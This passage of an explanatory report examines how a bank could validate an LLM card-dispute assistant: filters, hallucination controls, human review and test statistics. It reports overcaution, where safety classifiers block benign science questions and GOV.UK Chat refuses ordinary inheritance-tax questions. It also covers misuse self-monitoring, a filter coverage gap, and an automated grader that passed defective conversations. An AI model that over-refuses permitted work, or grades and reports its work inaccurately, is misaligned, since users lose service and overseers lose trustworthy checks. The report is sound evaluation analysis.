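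Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's statement at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch. But in independent tests reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards cut the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. A low overall rate can hide a group of users who get hardly any service, so the bank should measure false blocks separately for groups such as Spanish speakers and fraud victims, whose messages may resemble the ones it wants to stop.

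In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to spell out benign uses and retrained it, which cut the biology switches by about 85%. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient one. In September, Anthropic again accepted some over-blocking for Fable 5.1, this time because the model is more capable in cybersecurity.

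Anthropic's most recent results are for a check that doesn't block anything. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe how Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after it responds. In October they reported that Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The comparison is with another classifier, so misuse that both overlook doesn't count as a miss. Zhang and colleagues also say self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't found.

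### What filters reduce and what they leave

Filters reduce harm that is recognisable from the text they check, such as instructions for a weapon or a transfer above a stated limit. They work only on traffic that passes through them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a gap in coverage that lasted 11 months. A bank could have a similar gap in a staff test page or an old version of its app. A validator can look for gaps by listing every route to the model and sending a forbidden test message through each.

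Filters also can't catch a violation that depends on facts outside the text. A customer who doesn't mention that the parcel arrived will send the same message as an honest one, and telling them apart would require the delivery records.

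## Reducing nonsensical and false outputs

Suppose a customer asks the card-dispute assistant how long they have to dispute a payment. The assistant says 120 days, but the deadline is 60. The scope classifier passes the question because it concerns a card dispute, and the harm filter passes the answer because it is polite and breaks no rule of conduct. Neither has the bank's dispute rules, so neither can detect the wrong deadline.

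Readers can rarely tell from the wording that an answer is false. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review for lawyers, cites an earlier study of more than 800,000 legal questions in which models' expressed confidence did not correlate with their accuracy. Nonsensical answers, such as a reply that repeats one sentence or breaks off halfway, are easier to catch because the fault is visible in the text.

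### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the full fare and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its reply, didn't cover trips that were already over.

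In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which page to trust. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

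Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Staff may have written its replies in advance, so the case isn't evidence of how often language models make things up. The case is still useful for comparing controls because the right answer was one click away.

A check that compared the reply with the linked page would probably have caught the contradiction. A software rule that applications must come before travel would also have caught it. A fixed output format would not have helped, because the reply was well formed. Asking the question ten times would not have exposed the error if the chatbot gave the same wrong answer each time. The link gave Moffatt a way to check the answer, but Moffatt relied on the chatbot, and the tribunal found that reasonable.

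### Fixed output formats

Developers can make a model answer in a fixed structure. The card-dispute assistant might have to fill in three fields: a short explanation, a deadline as a whole number of days, and the number of the rule it relied on. Ordinary software then rejects any answer that doesn't fit this structure. In a stricter version, the software blocks invalid tokens while the model is writing, so the model can't produce a badly formed answer.

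*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that one GPT-4o model matched complicated formats 93% of the time through training alone, and 100% of the time once software restricted which tokens it could generate. This is a clean comparison of the model with and without the restriction, but it measures only format. If the correct deadline is 60, an output of 120 would still match a format that requires a whole number.

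Requiring a set format improves factual accuracy indirectly, by making the output easier for other software to check. For example, if the assistant must give a rule number, a simple lookup can confirm that the rule exists. The Government Digital Service uses structured inputs and outputs in GOV.UK Chat, and reports that these and other changes to the generation step significantly improved accuracy and stopped the model inventing links. The reported results don't separate the effect of the format from that of the new prompts.

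The bank can go further and have software, instead of the model, supply certain facts. The software could insert the status of a dispute from the bank's records into the reply, or calculate the deadline from the payment date. The model then couldn't get those facts wrong, although it could still attach them to the wrong payment. This works only for facts that someone has identified in advance.

### Answering from retrieved documents

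The most common remedy for false answers is to retrieve relevant documents and instruct the model to answer only from them. This helps most when the facts have changed since the model was trained. LLRX describes a law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied an administrative law doctrine that the US Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024, a month after the model's knowledge cutoff. A system that retrieved the new ruling could have avoided the mistake.

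In 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested claims by sellers of legal research tools that retrieval almost eliminates hallucinations (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They registered their plan in advance, asked more than 200 legal questions and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%.

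Retrieval probably accounts for some of the gap between GPT-4 and Lexis+ AI, but differences between the underlying models may also explain part of it. The vendors' systems were closed, so the researchers couldn't test the same product without retrieval.

The errors show two ways retrieval can fail. Westlaw's tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, so it added something that wasn't in its sources. Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion cases that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. That standard appears in thousands of real documents, so a model could reproduce one accurately and still be wrong. Magesh and colleagues point out that a search based on similar wording can return documents from the wrong jurisdiction or period. An old version of the bank's dispute rules will look almost identical to the current one, so the bank should remove it from the collection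 rather than rely on the search to rank it lower.

A search can also return eight passages that repeat the general rule and miss the one that gives an exception. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes how the help desk of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures, tries to prevent this. Its search finds 30 candidate passages and chooses eight, preferring relevant passages that differ from those already picked. This makes the exception more likely to be included, provided it was among the 30.

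#### Later tests of legal tools

Tools have changed a great deal since 2024. The testing company Vals AI tried several products in July 2025, according to LLRX's summary of its report. Three legal tools scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The questions and scoring differed from those of Magesh and colleagues, so the rise from 65% to about 80% doesn't measure progress. The results do suggest that a general model with good search can match a specialised product on many questions, though accuracy fell by 14 points on surveys of several states' laws.

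LLRX also describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as students without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. The trial is informative because it measured the finished work, after the students had a chance to correct it. But the two tools ran on different models, so the trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval either.

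*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that retrieval can increase wrong answers. Without documents, Google's Gemma model answered only 10.2% of questions wrongly, largely because it often declined to answer. When it received documents that didn't contain enough information, it answered 66.1% wrongly. The relevant-looking text apparently made the model more likely to answer.

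### Declining when the evidence is missing

A model therefore has to detect when its documents don't answer the question. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this and other problems that arise in company systems, using 983 test cases built from 491 real queries in fields such as law, medicine and energy. In 447 cases, irrelevant documents were mixed with useful ones. In 227, the documents were on the right topic but lacked the answer, and in 309 they contradicted each other.

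Claude Opus 4.5 was the best at declining to answer when the answer was missing, but did so in only 42.7% of cases. The standard version of Qwen3-30B declined in 6.6%. DeepSeek-R1 recognised only 44.3% of contradictions, and GPT-4.1 recognised 18.5%.

An obvious response is to instruct the model to report when evidence is missing or contradictory. Some test cases included explicit instructions to do this and others didn't. With the instructions, all 13 models were significantly better at recognising contradictions, but only two were significantly better at declining to answer when evidence was insufficient. Miao and colleagues suggest that a model can find a contradiction in the text, whereas to decline it must judge whether the evidence is enough and set aside what it learned in training. However, the cases with instructions weren't the same as those without, so differences in difficulty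 may explain some of the effect.

Extra reasoning helped more. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering declined 18.1 percentage points more often than the standard version. This is one of the closest comparisons available, although the two versions were also trained differently.

*EnterpriseRAG* also measured how well models followed instructions when some of the documents they were given were irrelevant. The best model followed 83.8% of individual instructions, but only 26.8% of its answers followed all of them. Miao and colleagues call this a collapse, though much of the gap may come from the number of instructions each answer had to follow. If a model follows each of seven instructions 83.8% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all seven in 0.838⁷, or about 29%, of its answers. A bank that gives its assistant fewer instructions, or enforces some of them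 in software, can expect more answers that meet every requirement.

The models in this test came out in 2025 or earlier, and results vary with the material. In the World Bank audit, GPT-5 refused 72.2% of on-topic questions whose answers weren't in the documents. Even that rate may be too low for the card-dispute assistant. If 5% of its 90,000 in-scope conversations (4,500) contained such a question and it declined 72.2% of them, it would still answer 1,251. If all those answers were unsupported, they would make up 1.4% of in-scope conversations, above the bank's limit of 1%.

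#### The cost of declining

An assistant can lower its error rate across all questions by answering fewer of them. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, the third legal tool that Magesh and colleagues tested, hallucinated on roughly 17% of questions, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, because it refused, missed the point or left out citations. At least two in five of the remaining answers were hallucinations. A bank should therefore ask for the error rate among complete answers as well as among all questions.

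The Protein Data Bank's help desk handles off-topic messages and missing evidence separately. A classifier rejects off-topic messages, such as sales pitches, before the search begins. The system prompt then instructs the model to say when the retrieved passages are insufficient and to direct the user to a feedback form that reaches the support team. The card-dispute assistant could similarly transfer customers to staff when it lacks the evidence to answer. If it could only refuse, the customer would get no answer, and the refusal would also count towards the bank's 2% limit on false blocks.

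### Checking the answer after the model writes it

#### Comparing each claim with its source

Suppose the assistant writes, "You have 120 days to dispute a payment, and you should send your receipt." A claim checker splits this into two statements and looks for a passage that supports each one. It finds a rule about receipts, but the rule on deadlines gives 60 days. The surrounding software can then delete the first statement, ask the model to rewrite it, or send the conversation to staff.

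Miao and colleagues used the same procedure to score their 13 models, and the results suggest how many claims such a checker would flag. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the retrieved text supported between 63.9% and 76.8% of the claims, depending on the model. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, because a model can add correct facts from its training. A bank that deleted every unsupported claim would lose those too. That loss is worth accepting for claims about a dispute deadline, but keeping an unsupported explanation of what a chargeback is may do no harm.

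The checker is usually another language model, which makes its own mistakes. It also can't detect errors in the source document, and it may overlook errors caused by what the answer leaves out. For example, "You can dispute this payment" may match the rule on one page, while another page excludes payments to betting companies.

To look for omissions, the software can reverse the check by listing the important facts in the retrieved passages and checking whether the answer includes them. *EnterpriseRAG* has a similar measure, which gives core facts 70% of the weight and supplementary facts 30%. The best score was 68.5%, so even the most complete model left out a lot. But this check also depends on retrieval, because it only covers facts in the retrieved passages. If the search didn't find the page about betting companies, both checks will pass the answer.

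#### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) turned this into a test in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

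Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If all ten answers give 60 days, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is zero. If five give 60 days, three give 90 and two give 120, the entropy is about 1.03. The bank could withhold answers when the entropy is above some threshold.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an average AUROC of 0.79. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The method is therefore useful for deciding which answers to check first, but too weak to certify an answer as correct.

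Its main limitation is that it can't detect a consistent mistake. If the assistant retrieves last year's rules, it may answer "120 days" all ten times, and the entropy will then be zero. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, and they don't claim that it finds errors a model has learned. The method also multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

#### Formal rule checks

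When a policy has clear conditions, developers can write its rules in formal logic. For example, a rule might allow customers to dispute a payment only within 60 days of the statement date. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that they can still dispute a payment from a statement dated 75 days ago. A language model translates this answer into values (75 days, dispute permitted), and a program called a solver finds that the values contradict the rule.

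The solver gives the same result every time and can identify which rule the answer breaks. It is particularly good at combinations of conditions, which people and language models easily muddle. The translation can still introduce mistakes. If the model reads "75 days ago" as the date of the payment instead of the statement, the solver will check the wrong claim. Somebody also has to translate the policy and notice when it changes.

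Amazon Web Services launched a product of this kind in 2025 and advertises verification accuracy of up to 99%. That is the best case, so the bank would need to measure accuracy on its own rules. Many answers, such as advice on which evidence is most convincing, don't follow from rules that anyone could formalise.

### GOV.UK Chat from the first pilot to the app

GOV.UK Chat combines several of these controls, and its builders have published results at most stages of its development.

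| Stage | Users and questions | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| First pilot, 2023 | 1,000 people invited; 157 survey responses | Nearly 70% found answers useful; "a few cases" of hallucination; no accuracy rate |
| Web pilot | 10,136 users, 23,838 questions | Staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand |
| App pilot, 2025 | 641 users, 2,670 questions | Staff reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
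| Soft launch, from March 2026 | More than 7,800 users, 15,000 questions by mid-May | Performance at "the same level" as the recent pilot |

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that the first version of the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, wasn't accurate enough for a government website. Most of its hallucinations were responses to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team later enabled the system to ask users clarifying questions.

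Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the figure published in March 2026. In between, the team changed the model, the search, the prompts, the question handling and the guardrails. The Government Digital Service credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed. Running the current model on the same questions with one control switched off at a time would show this.

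The 90% presumably also covers only the questions that the system answers. If it answers 88% of in-scope questions and 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer. An answer counts as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content. According to the team, inaccurate answers have often covered some parts of a question and missed others.

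#### Independent tests

Tests by outsiders found the same kind of fault. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports on tax questions that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, put to the chatbot in May. The chatbot correctly explained when someone with savings interest has to file a tax return. But when asked about giving a house to a sister, it said no capital gains tax would be due, although tax can be due, based on the house's market value.

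Another question was whether someone with a pension of £33,000 had to give back their winter fuel payment. The chatbot said no, but the £35,000 limit applies to total income, so the answer could be wrong for someone who also has other income. The chatbot went on to suggest checking this, but people who read only the first line would miss that advice. LITRG found lower accuracy than the official 90%, but it used a small set of questions, all about tax.

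When the consumer group Which? asked about tax on rental income, the answer was mostly correct but left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* discusses a similar case, in which the AI reportedly left out a threshold and didn't ask for the information needed to tell whether it applied. Checking each claim against its source might not catch these omissions.

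Which? also asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax and got no answer. The reason given in one refusal was that the response might be unclear or misleading, or might amount to professional advice. According to the Government Digital Service, the output guardrail checks language, tone, quality and whether an answer gives advice. These checks can let through a false statement about capital gains tax because it sounds like information, while stopping a general question about inheritance tax that seems to ask for advice.

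The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) gives no newer accuracy figure. The app's warnings that AI can make mistakes can change who pays for an error, but they don't make its answers more accurate. Air Canada had to pay because Moffatt could reasonably rely on its chatbot, but Which? thinks a British taxpayer is unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming GOV.UK Chat, because the app repeatedly tells people to check its answers.

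### Human review

Whether a warning reduces harm depends on how well people check the answers. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users believed answers couldn't be wrong because they came from GOV.UK, and others believed they could spot any mistakes. The team rewrote the chatbot's introduction to correct these beliefs.

Sharma regards review by employees, who know more than customers, as the most important control on hallucination. Psychologists have studied this kind of review for decades, and their findings are a reason to measure reviewers' performance as carefully as the software's.

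People's attention falls quickly when they monitor something for a long time. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

People also miss more faults when faults are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Haste may explain some of these misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response. But many of the misses remained when Van Wert, Horowitz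 and Wolfe (2009) tried this with more realistic images of luggage. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of a chatbot's faults as the chatbot improves and its faults become rarer.

People tend to accept a suggested answer, which adds another problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this with a simulated flying task in *Does automation bias decision-making?*. People using an automated aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for people monitoring the instruments without an aid.

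Expertise helps reviewers catch false outputs, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 45%.

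None of these studies involved people comparing a chatbot's answer with a written rule. That task may be easier than finding a tumour, or more tedious. The bank can measure how many false answers its reviewers catch by mixing known false answers into their ordinary work.

#### Directing reviewers to flagged answers

One response to this evidence is to send reviewers only the answers that look wrong in some way. Suppose 3% of the assistant's 90,000 in-scope answers, or 2,700, are false, and each review takes two minutes. If staff review every answer, false ones are rare and staff miss 30% of them.

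Now suppose that a claim checker flags 80% of the false answers and 5% of the others, and staff review only the flagged answers. A third of the answers they review are false, and they miss only 10% of those. All these figures are invented, though the two miss rates are close to those Wolfe and colleagues measured.

| | Staff review every answer | Staff review flagged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 90,000 | 6,525 |
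| Staff time a month | 3,000 hours | 218 hours |
| False answers that reviewers miss | 810 | 216 |
| False answers that nobody reviews | 0 | 540 |
| False answers that reach customers | 810 (0.90%) | 756 (0.84%) |

Both arrangements meet the bank's 1% limit, but the second takes about a fourteenth of the time. It also gives most customers their answer immediately, whereas under the first everyone has to wait for a member of staff.

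A large medical trial supports the idea. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported the first results of Sweden's MASAI trial, which divided about 80,000 women between two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, software rated each scan's risk, and generally only the riskiest scans got two readers while the rest got one. Radiologists in the software group did 44% less reading and detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, so better targeting wasn't the only difference between the groups. At least one radiologist also still read every scan, whereas no one looks at the bank's 540 unflagged false answers.

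To learn about those, the bank also has to review a random sample of unflagged answers. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, shows how small such a sample can be. The Home Office uses AI to summarise asylum cases, and its subject experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July. The spot checks found a higher error rate than the pilot had. A small sample can reveal a problem like this, but reviewers can correct only the summaries they check.

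## Testing the wrapped system as a whole

A system can fail even when most of its parts work. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) tested an assistant that chemists use at the drug company AstraZeneca. On 70 questions, it called the right software tools 90% of the time, but only 43% of its answers were complete. It often ran the tools correctly but left some of the results out of its reply, which a test that covered only the tools would have missed.

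To test the whole system, validators can follow six steps, most of which belong to one of the three components of validation:

| Step | Component |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the configuration | Conceptual soundness: it fixes the design that the validators are judging |
| 2. Build a test set that the developers haven't seen | Outcomes analysis |
| 3. Run each case several times and in different wordings | Outcomes analysis |
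| 4. Grade the answers | Outcomes analysis |
| 5. Compare the results with the acceptance limits | Outcomes analysis, and a baseline for ongoing monitoring |
| 6. Remove one control at a time | Conceptual soundness: it checks whether each control does what its designers assumed |

Before launch, there are no real customer outcomes to check, such as lost refunds, so the graders have to compare the answers with the bank's rules.

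The Wells Fargo framework by Bhattacharyya and colleagues also sorts its tests by component. It lists six reviews under conceptual soundness, including data quality, fairness and the reasons for choosing the foundation model, and five under outcomes analysis, which cover performance, robustness, weak spots, hallucination and toxic language. It also lists six kinds of control (users, uses, inputs, outputs, human review and warnings) and has validators check that the required ones are in place before launch. The framework is thorough, but it includes no test results, so it doesn't show how many faults these reviews would find.

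### Freezing the configuration

The validators first record everything that could change an answer. For the card-dispute assistant, they record the dated version of the foundation model, the system prompt, the collection of dispute rules, the filters and their thresholds, and the tools the assistant can call. Bhattacharyya and colleagues add to this list the settings that control how the model chooses its words, including any random number generator. If a developer improves the prompt halfway through the test, the results come from two systems.

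The development and production copies can also behave differently, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that validators send the same prompts to both. Because the wording of the answers varies anyway, it makes more sense to compare their meaning, or how often each copy fails.

The bank may not control all of the configuration. In the drug-discovery test, the model provider's content filter blocked four of the 70 questions. A customer describing a fraud might trigger a similar filter, and the bank would find out only by testing through the same vendor service its customers will use.

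### Building the test set

The test set needs ordinary requests, rare ones and out-of-scope ones. The bank can take ordinary requests from phone calls and messages about card disputes, after removing personal details. Rare requests might include a dispute on a dead relative's account or a payment in a foreign currency. Most of the out-of-scope requests should closely resemble requests that are in scope.

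If rare requests are more common in the test than in real traffic, the validators have to weight the results. Suppose rare requests make up 20% of the test but only 2% of real traffic, and the assistant is wrong on 10% of them and 1% of the others. The raw error rate is 2.8%, but the rate customers would experience is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 10%, or 1.18%.

The developers must not see the test cases before the test, because they could fix the assistant's answers to those questions without improving it in general. If they use the failures to revise the prompt, the validators need new cases for the next test.

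Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*, describe a way to generate test cases for systems that answer from documents. Software groups passages with similar meanings into topics and samples passages from every topic. A language model then writes questions about them. Some questions need a single fact, and others need reasoning or several passages. For the card-dispute assistant, this would make the questions more likely to cover rarely read pages, such as the one on payments to betting companies.

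Questions written from a passage have answers in that passage, so they can't show what the assistant does when the evidence is missing. They also probably use the document's vocabulary, which makes the search easier than it would be with a worried customer's words. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore add questions on topics outside the documents, misleading inputs, and inputs with spelling mistakes or slang.

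### How many cases the bank needs

Suppose the validators run n independent cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, the bank therefore needs about 3,000 clean cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives 299 clean trials as the requirement for a rate of 1%. The card-dispute assistant's limits need the following numbers:

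| Failure | Limit | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope answer | 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Harmful or rule-breaking answer | 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,371 |
| False or unsupported answer | 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Wrong refusal | 2% | 149 | 236 |

These are minimums. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses the same bound for object detection with laser sensors and describes it as necessary but not sufficient, because any failure raises the number.

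A test that allows no failures is also likely to reject a good assistant. An assistant that gives false answers 0.5% of the time is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a false answer. With 2,000 cases, the validators could accept up to 12 false answers and still have an upper bound on the false-answer rate below 1%. The same assistant would then pass about 79% of the time.

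The bank also has to count each important group separately. If a tenth of the 299 cases are in Spanish and all of them are clean, the upper bound for Spanish speakers is still about 10%. To show that the assistant meets the 1% limit in Spanish, the bank needs at least 299 Spanish cases.

The harmful requests are the hardest to collect. The bank expects about 1,000 a month, so a short pilot won't supply 1,497, and testers will have to write most of them. The upper bound then applies only to the kinds of request the testers thought of. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method of evaluating AI, similarly doesn't extend its result to kinds of case it hadn't tested. It found no false admissions in 20 cases, which gave an upper bound of 13.9%, within the 20% tolerance set in advance.

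### Repeated and reworded runs

Running 100 questions 30 times each produces 3,000 answers, but not 3,000 independent cases. The assistant may get a question right or wrong all 30 times, depending on which rule it retrieves. Either way, the last 29 runs provide little information about other questions customers might ask.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this:

effective number of cases = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

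Here m is the number of runs per question, and ρ measures how similar the results are for the same question. The effective number of runs is all 3,000 if those results are unrelated (ρ = 0) and only 100 if they are always identical (ρ = 1). With ρ at 0.8, it is 3,000 ÷ 24.2, or about 124. If no run fails, the validators can't estimate ρ, so the safe choice is to count the 100 questions instead of the runs and report an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate.

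*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found this problem in AI developers' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, which can't substitute for independent trials.

Reworded versions of a question aren't independent either. Granqvist and colleagues wrote 20 questions and had a language model rewrite each at four levels of formality. They found no strong evidence that formality affected answer quality after excluding five runs that failed because the assistant reached its step limit and four that the content filter refused. With those runs included, the most formal versions seemed to get the worst answers, but four of the five runs that reached the step limit were versions of the same question.

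Repeated runs are still useful for finding faults that appear only sometimes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran safety prompts 20 times each on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and took the majority verdict for each prompt. A single run agreed with the majority 92.5% of the time. The bank should record the share of runs that fail instead of the majority verdict, because a prompt that produces a harmful answer in 3 of 20 runs would still count as safe under a majority standard.

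If a question fails in 5% of runs, five runs have a 23% chance of revealing the fault and 20 runs have a 64% chance. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that extra runs added little after about 20 to 50 per prompt. The bank could therefore run every case five times, and the cases where an error would do the most harm 20 times.

A test case that fails in one run out of five should count as a fifth of a failure if it represents an ordinary customer, who usually asks once. If it represents an attack, it should count as a whole failure, because an attacker can keep trying.

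### Grading the answers

The bank needs at least 1,825 cases to meet the no-failure minimums. This total counts the in-scope questions once, because the same questions can test for both false answers and wrong refusals. Running each case five times would produce 9,125 answers. If people spent two minutes on each answer, grading would take about 304 hours. Software can check the actions and deadlines, but a person or an automated grader has to check most of the text.

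Sudjianto and colleagues prefer to grade by measuring similarity, because a language model used as a grader may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and validators can't easily see how it reached its verdict. One of their measures compares each sentence in an answer with every sentence in the retrieved documents, and averages the best matches:

groundedness = (1/k) × Σ (highest similarity between answer sentence i and any source sentence)

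Here k is the number of sentences in the answer. The calculation is easy to inspect, but "You have 120 days" and "You have 60 days" would probably get a high similarity score. Sudjianto and colleagues offer a second measure, which uses a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It should be better at catching such contradictions.

They then calibrate the scores in two stages. First, people label a sample of answers, and a statistical model estimates from those labels how likely people are to accept an answer with a given score. Second, a method called conformal prediction uses another labelled sample to determine when a score is clear enough to settle the verdict. A person judges the remaining answers.

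At a 90% confidence level, the method's possible verdicts will include the human verdict for about 90% of answers, provided that new answers resemble the labelled ones. But this is an average over all answers. If only 1% of answers were bad, a method that approved everything would be right 99% of the time but miss every bad answer. The paper illustrates the method with plots but gives no error rates, so the bank would have to measure how many false answers the method catches.

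#### How well graders agree with people

Granqvist and colleagues checked their grader against five human experts before using it. The experts scored 30 answers for completeness, relevance, clarity and whether the assistant had stayed within its scope. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of four candidate graders. After the researchers gave it 20 of the scored answers, its agreement with the experts' majority verdict on the other ten rose from 0.80 to 0.86.

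The measure gives half credit when the grader is one step away from the experts on a three-step scale, so 0.86 doesn't mean the grader agreed with them 86% of the time. With ten answers and four scores for each, the improvement comes to about 2.5 points out of 40. The experts' majority score for relevance or clarity was never a failing one, so the study can't show how many irrelevant or unclear answers the grader would catch.

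Before the extra examples, the grader was stricter than the experts in all seven of their disagreements on completeness and more lenient in all four on clarity. It gave a good clarity score to a neatly formatted error message. In a separate set of questions, it marked correct refusals as incomplete because they didn't contain the requested information. Grading the card-dispute assistant this way would penalise it for refusing to predict who will win a dispute, so the bank needs to grade refusals separately.

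The experts also often disagreed with each other. Individual experts marked between 1 and 13 of 30 answers as falling short on scope. Borderline cases with recorded decisions, like those in the bank's use statement, would probably narrow this range.

#### A grader that flagged nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The assistant's automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in the same conversations. Many of the assistant's faults involved several messages. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and then told the assistant to confirm the order anyway. A grader that checks only the tone of the last reply can miss the allergy risk.

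But the grader had recorded many of the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes on 125 about a suspected bug. Of those notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, and it filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its form had no suitable category. None of the notes could fail a conversation, because the developers had made the final check depend only on crashes and a few fixed rules. A bank can test for this kind of fault by running known errors through the whole grading process and checking that each one produces a failing verdict.

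The test conversations deliberately included many difficult situations, so the defect rate would probably be lower among real customers. People miss defects too. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, they disagreed on eight, and in seven of those cases one person had missed a real defect.

### Correcting an automated grader's count

An automated grader's count is wrong in two ways, because it misses some failures and flags some good answers. If the bank knows both error rates, it can correct the count:

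estimated true rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose the grader flags 6% of the assistant's answers. On answers that people have already labelled, it catches 80% of failures and clears 97% of good answers, so its false-flag rate is 3%:

estimated true rate = (0.06 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77 = 3.9%

Among 1,000 answers with 39 failures, the grader would catch about 31 of the failures and wrongly flag about 29 of the 961 good answers, for a total of about 60 flags.

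Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

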